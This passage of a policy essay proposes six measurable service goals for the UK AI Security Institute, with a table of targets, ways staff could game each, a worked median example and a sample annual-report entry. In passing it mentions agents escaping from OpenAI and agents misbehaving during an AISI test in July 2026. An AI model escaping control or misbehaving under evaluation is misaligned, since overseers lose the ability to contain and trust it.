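- It should track the work that each target might displace. A deadline for testing new models could delay retests of older ones, much as follow-up patients waited in Bristol.
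- It should keep a target for several years. If each good result raises next year's target, staff have a reason not to do too well.
- Someone outside the body should check a random sample of the records, without announcing which weeks they will cover.

Bevan and Hood recommended better auditing and less predictable measurement for similar reasons. A safety body should also keep the stakes low. Publishing and explaining a missed goal gives staff some reason to improve, without the strong reason to cheat that they would have if their jobs were threatened.

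### Six goals for a safety body

The targets below are starting points, and AISI should adjust them after a year of measurements. The first three and the last concern service and timing, and the other two are closer to outcomes.

| Goal and formula | Target | Public data so far | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from a frontier model's release to AISI's published evaluation | 14 days | 6 days for Claude Mythos Preview, from its announcement; about three and a half weeks for GPT-6 Astra; no overall figure | Leave out models that AISI never evaluated |
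| Frontier models tested before release / all frontier models released | 80% | Unknown; in September 2026 AISI had tested Astra early but not Mythos 5.1 | Count a one-hour test, or stop calling an untested model "frontier" |
| Committee requests met within 20 sitting days / all committee requests | 90% | Unknown | Count the offer of an unusable date as meeting the request |
| Serious weaknesses that developers fixed within 90 days / all serious weaknesses AISI reported to them | 75% | "Dozens" of weaknesses found in 2025; number fixed unknown | Report many weaknesses that are easy to fix |
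| Correct answers in a quiz a month after a briefing / all answers | 70% | Unknown | Ask easy questions |
| Publications released by their announced date / all publications with an announced date | 90% | Unknown; new standards due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Announce a date only when the work is finished |

AISI could easily report by mistake that it met the first goal if it left out the models it never evaluated. Suppose companies release seven frontier models in a year, and AISI publishes evaluations of five of them after 6, 9, 14, 25 and 40 days but never evaluates the other two. The median of the five is 14 days, which meets the target. But the two unevaluated models have the longest delays, so they belong at the end of the list. The median of all seven is then the fourth value, 25 days, which misses the target by 11 days.

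For the second goal, someone has to decide which models are at the frontier before knowing whether AISI tested them. AISI could use an outside rule, such as including every model that scores within five points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It would also have to publish the minimum set of tests that counts as testing a model. The result depends partly on developers and the US government, so the dashboard should show how many models AISI requested and how many requests the companies refused. With 10 launches in a year, one refusal changes the result by 10 percentage points, so AISI should print "8 of 10" beside "80%".

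The committee goal has a loophole because recesses do not count towards the time limit. By a rough count, the three months that Byrne's committee waited for AISI in 2026 included at most about 20 sitting days, so AISI could have met the goal despite that wait. AISI should add a second limit of 60 calendar days and let the committee's clerk decide whether it has met a request. The goal should also cover letters that ministers answer with AISI's help. In September the House of Commons science committee gave Narayan two weeks to reply about the escaped OpenAI agents, a stricter deadline than the goal in the table.

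To prevent gaming of the fourth goal, AISI can grade each weakness before it contacts the developer and retest the model before it marks the weakness as fixed. An adviser who works for Parliament can write the quiz. For the last goal, AISI needs to fix a list of the year's planned publications each January, so that it cannot avoid a deadline by never announcing one.

Under the invented figures above, the entry for the first goal might read:

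> **We missed our target for publishing evaluations of new models.** Our median time from release to publication was 25 days, against a target of 14. We published evaluations of five of the seven frontier models released this year. One developer refused us access to the sixth, and we lacked the staff to test the seventh. We have moved two testers from other work and expect to meet the target next year. Parliament's adviser checked the release and publication dates.

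This entry separates the refusal, which a minister may be able to do something about, from the staff shortage, which AISI can fix itself.

### Research that nobody can schedule

Researchers can object that a body often could not have set its best work as a target. AISI's report on its July 2026 incident may be among the most useful things it published that year, and nobody could have planned it. Judging the team by the number of tests completed would also have given it a reason to keep the tests running when the agents misbehaved.

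The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for the parts of a job that are easy to measure draw effort away from the parts that are not. A fixed salary can then produce better work than a bonus. This is a good argument against setting targets for research, such as a number of papers to publish. The UK government cited AISI's ten peer-reviewed papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, as a sign of its standing. If ten papers became the target, researchers could meet it by splitting each of five good studies into two papers.

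None of the six goals specifies what AISI should discover or how many papers it should write. AISI can promise a committee an answer within 20 sitting days, just as an emergency department can promise to see patients within four hours without promising a diagnosis. A late evaluation or an unanswered letter counts as a failure, however good AISI's research is that year.

Meeting deadlines still takes staff time from long projects, such as the simulated network that took AISI five months to build, but the loss seems manageable. If each launch occupied ten people for two weeks and there were 20 launches a year, the evaluations would take 400 person-weeks. That is about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,400 weeks that AISI's 100 or so technical staff work each year. If the number of launches doubled, AISI could limit the goal to the most capable models instead of rushing every test.

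Judgement is a better way to assess the research itself than counting. Every two or three years, AISI could ask outside scientists to read a selection of its work and publish their opinion. The scientists should choose some of the studies at random and include projects that AISI abandoned, because a selection made by AISI would have the same weakness as its year in review.
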